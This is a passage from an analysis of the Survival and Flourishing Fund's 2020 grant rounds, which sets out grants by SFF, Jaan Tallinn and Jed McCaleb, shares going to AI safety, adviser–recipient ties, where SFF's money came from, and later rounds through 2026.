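| The Center for Election Science | $44,000 | none | none | $44,000 |
| RadicalxChange Foundation | none | $26,000 | $13,000 | $39,000 |
| The Future Society | $37,000 | none | none | $37,000 |
| Generation Pledge | $37,000 | none | none | $37,000 |
| The Roots of Progress | none | $21,000 | $14,000 | $35,000 |
| Center for Applied Utilitarianism | $21,000 | none | none | $21,000 |
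| AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society | none | $20,000 | none | $20,000 |
| Effective Thesis | none | $15,000 | none | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$650,000** | **$2,705,000** | **$250,000** | **$3,605,000** |

CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It may have received slightly more than the table shows. *CHAI and BERI Receive Donations* (CHAI, 2020) gives its grant as $799,000, $20,000 more than SFF lists. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the round's total as $3.625 million, which is also $20,000 more than the listed grants add up to. The simplest explanation is that CHAI received $799,000 and nobody corrected the list. However, Tallinn's grants in the two rounds of 2020 also add up to exactly $3.625 million, so someone at SFF could have copied the wrong total, although that would not explain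 CHAI's own figure.

The Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory (a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together), was the only recipient of "conditional support". SFF did not publish the conditions. The Research Scholars Programme gave people early in their careers time to do research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

Several smaller recipients worked on how societies govern themselves. The Center for Innovative Governance Research, better known as the Charter Cities Institute, promotes new cities with their own rules. The Center for Election Science campaigns for different voting methods, and RadicalxChange develops new ones. The Roots of Progress, which Tallinn had already supported in 2019, was Jason Crawford's writing about the history of technology. Generation Pledge encourages heirs to large fortunes to give away part of their inheritance.

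Some of the smallest grants may have changed after the announcement. SFF first listed the Centre for Effective Altruism as the receiving charity for the $21,000 grant to the Center for Applied Utilitarianism, but its homepage now lists "N/A", which may mean SFF never paid the grant.

### More money for AI safety, mostly because of one centre

The table below classifies recipients by the same rule as for the first half of the year. BERI is the hardest to classify. SFF described the $247,000 for BERI as general support, but CHAI said the money was for BERI's collaboration with CHAI, so the table lists BERI under AI safety.

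| Main work | From SFF | From Tallinn | From McCaleb | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy: CHAI, MIRI, BERI, Modeling Cooperation, The Future Society, AI ethics conference | $37,000 | $1,663,000 | none | $1,700,000 |
| Several existential risks: Future of Life Institute, Research Scholars Programme, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, Median Group | $241,000 | $753,000 | $56,000 | $1,050,000 |
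| Community and careers: CFAR, Effective Thesis | $212,000 | $34,000 | $23,000 | $269,000 |
| Other | $160,000 | $255,000 | $171,000 | $586,000 |

By this count, AI safety received 47 percent of the money, up from 31 percent in the first half. Moving BERI to the second row lowers the figure to 40 percent. The increase depends on CHAI, because AI safety received only 26 percent of the money that didn't go to CHAI or BERI.

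Adding the groups that studied several existential risks brings the share to 76 percent. The looser count for the first half, which also included LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, gave 82 percent. So the funders may have shifted more towards organisations that worked on little besides AI than towards AI as a subject.

The three funders again divided their money differently. Tallinn gave 61 percent of his to AI safety, while SFF gave 6 percent and McCaleb gave nothing. SFF spent two thirds of its money on CFAR and the Research Scholars Programme, and McCaleb spent more than half of his on Topos.

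### Comparing the two rounds

| Funder | First half | Second half | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $920,000 | $2,705,000 | $3,625,000 |
| SFF | $650,000 | $650,000 | $1,300,000 |
| McCaleb | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,820,000** | **$3,605,000** | **$5,425,000** |

All of the growth came from Tallinn. His share of the money rose from 51 percent to 75 percent, while SFF and McCaleb gave what they had given in the spring.

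SFF and McCaleb probably worked with fixed budgets. None of SFF's eight grants in the second half is a round number, but they add up to exactly $650,000, and McCaleb's five add up to exactly $250,000. These totals would be a strange coincidence if each had decided how much to spend grant by grant. McCaleb also gave $243,000 and $250,000 in the two rounds of 2021. Tallinn seems more likely to have arrived at his $2.705 million by judging how many good grants were available. Both rounds exceeded the top of their estimated range by about a fifth, and an extra $605,000 from Tallinn would be enough to explain the excess in the second half.

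Only four organisations received money in both rounds: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and The Future Society. One reason may be that SFF told applicants on the application form that if it granted their full request, it would assume they needed no more from it until their funding period ended, and that period had to last at least a year. An organisation funded in the spring therefore had little reason to apply again in the autumn. CFAR, Topos and Median Group, which were all among the largest recipients in late 2019, were absent in the spring and returned in the autumn, as one would expect if they applied once a year.

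The Longevity Research Institute, the largest recipient of late 2019, received no grant in either 2020 round. In the comments under *jaan tallinn's 2020 philanthropy overview*, a reader asked whether Tallinn now thought longevity research less important than reducing existential risk. He replied that he had always considered extending human life less important than extending the life of civilisation.

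MIRI received the most over the year, with $883,000, followed by CHAI with $779,000, the Future of Life Institute with $510,000 and LessWrong with $430,000. But if BERI spent its $247,000 on the collaboration with CHAI, CHAI benefited from over $1 million, more than MIRI did.

### Ties between advisers and recipients

Critch was a research scientist at CHAI and also had ties to BERI, CFAR and MIRI. Those four organisations received $1.823 million, half of the round's money. Critch may have been one of the four anonymous recommenders, but SFF published nothing that confirms or rules this out.

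The two named recommenders also had ties to recipients, Rogstad to BERI and Habryka to CFAR, the charity that hosted his LessWrong team. LessWrong received nothing in its own name this time, but CFAR received $254,000. Tallinn gave $347,000 to the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, up from $30,000 in the spring.

These ties were to be expected in 2020, when the field was small and the people best able to judge an organisation had often worked there. Tallinn also supplied $1.588 million of the $1.823 million from his own money, and he knew Critch well enough to judge his advice. Only CFAR's $212,000 came from SFF's account, which Critch and Rogstad advised. There is no evidence that any of them steered money improperly, and it is not known whether any of them recused themselves.

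Some of the ties became closer in the next round, in the first half of 2021. Habryka was a recommender again, and LessWrong received $1.055 million. Another recommender, Katja Grace, had founded AI Impacts, which received $303,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn also gave $898,000 to support Critch's work at CHAI.

### Where did SFF's own money come from?

SFF granted $3.1 million from its own account in 2019 and 2020, about $1.1 million more than its starting grant from BERI. Investment gains probably didn't cover the difference in little more than a year, unless the account held something that rose very quickly.

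BERI may have given more than the first $2 million. Impala, a company that provides data on foundations, lists $2.5 million in grants from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where SFF keeps its money. Impala's profile does not break that sum down by year, so BERI may have given part of it after 2020. Even if BERI had paid all of it to SFF by the end of 2020, $600,000 would still be unaccounted for.

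Tallinn's own figures are consistent with him having supplied the rest. In his overview he counted $4.3 million of "endpoint grants" in 2020, apparently meaning grants to organisations that do the work themselves rather than pass the money on. His named grants in the two rounds make up $3.625 million of this, leaving about $675,000. That is close to the $650,000 SFF spent in a single round, so he may have refilled SFF's account and counted what it then spent. But he could just as easily have given the $675,000 to organisations outside SFF's rounds.

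SFF attributes the $218,000 grant for the Research Scholars Programme to SAF on its homepage, but to itself in its announcement of the round. If SAF paid, SFF's own grants come to about $2.88 million and the gap shrinks to roughly $900,000. The homepage attribution may be a mistake, since SFF's grants reach the round figure of $650,000 only when this one is included.

### Funding after 2020

The next round was much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) estimated that $9 million to $10 million would be granted in June 2021, and the final total was $9.756 million. SFF no longer contributed from its own account, and its homepage shows no grants from that account since. McCaleb is not on the lists after 2021.

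The table below adds up SFF's totals for its S-process rounds, leaving out the grants of its Initiative Committee.

| Year | Total | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Tallinn, McCaleb, the Casey and Family Foundation |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Tallinn |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute, Blake Borgeson |
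| 2025 | $34.9 million | Tallinn |
| 2026, Main Round only | $63.6 million | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz |

The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Tallinn asked SFF to include it. The 2025 and 2026 figures are the amounts SFF expected to distribute. The 2025 figure comes from SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

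Much of the growth follows from a pledge Tallinn made in 2020 to give a minimum amount each year for five years. The minimum rose with the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2021 it was 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price, or $14.4 million, and *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* reports that he gave $22 million. In 2024, the pledge's last year, the minimum under the same formula was $42 million, and *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* reports that he gave $51 million.

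Two large donors provided the money in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had announced the year's rounds with Tallinn as the only funder, but Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined the Main Round. His part of the published grants was about $29 million, a little under half. SFF had estimated that the round would total between $14 million and $28 million, and his arrival explains much of why it reached $63.64 million. Tallinn's part alone, including matching pledges, was already above the estimated range.

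### What happened to the recipients of 2020

Eight of the 31 recipients of 2020 received money again in the 2026 Main Round. The amounts below include Tallinn's matching pledges, which depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere.

| Recipient | 2020 | 2026 Main Round |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, now part of Lightcone Infrastructure | $430,000 | $3,682,000 |
| Topos Institute | $295,000 | $643,000 |
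| BERI | $247,000 | $549,000 |
| The Future Society | $197,000 | $469,000 |
| AI Impacts | $60,000 | $351,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $74,000 | $108,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| CFAR | $254,000 | $5,000 |

Together they received about $5.8 million, less than a tenth of the round. Most of the rest went to organisations that SFF had not funded in 2020, many of them founded since then. Lightcone was the largest recipient of the 2026 round, as LessWrong had been in the first half of 2020. Moskovitz provided $3.011 million of Lightcone's money.

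The two largest recipients of 2020 are missing from this table. MIRI appears in the 2026 list only as the receiving charity for AI Impacts and another research project, although Tallinn had pledged MIRI a large sum the year before. CHAI is not named, but it may not have applied. The Future of Humanity Institute could not apply because Oxford closed it in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute later became a donor, contributing about $1.5 million to SFF's round in the second half of 2023, three times what it had received in 2020. The Future Society received $365,000 of that contribution.
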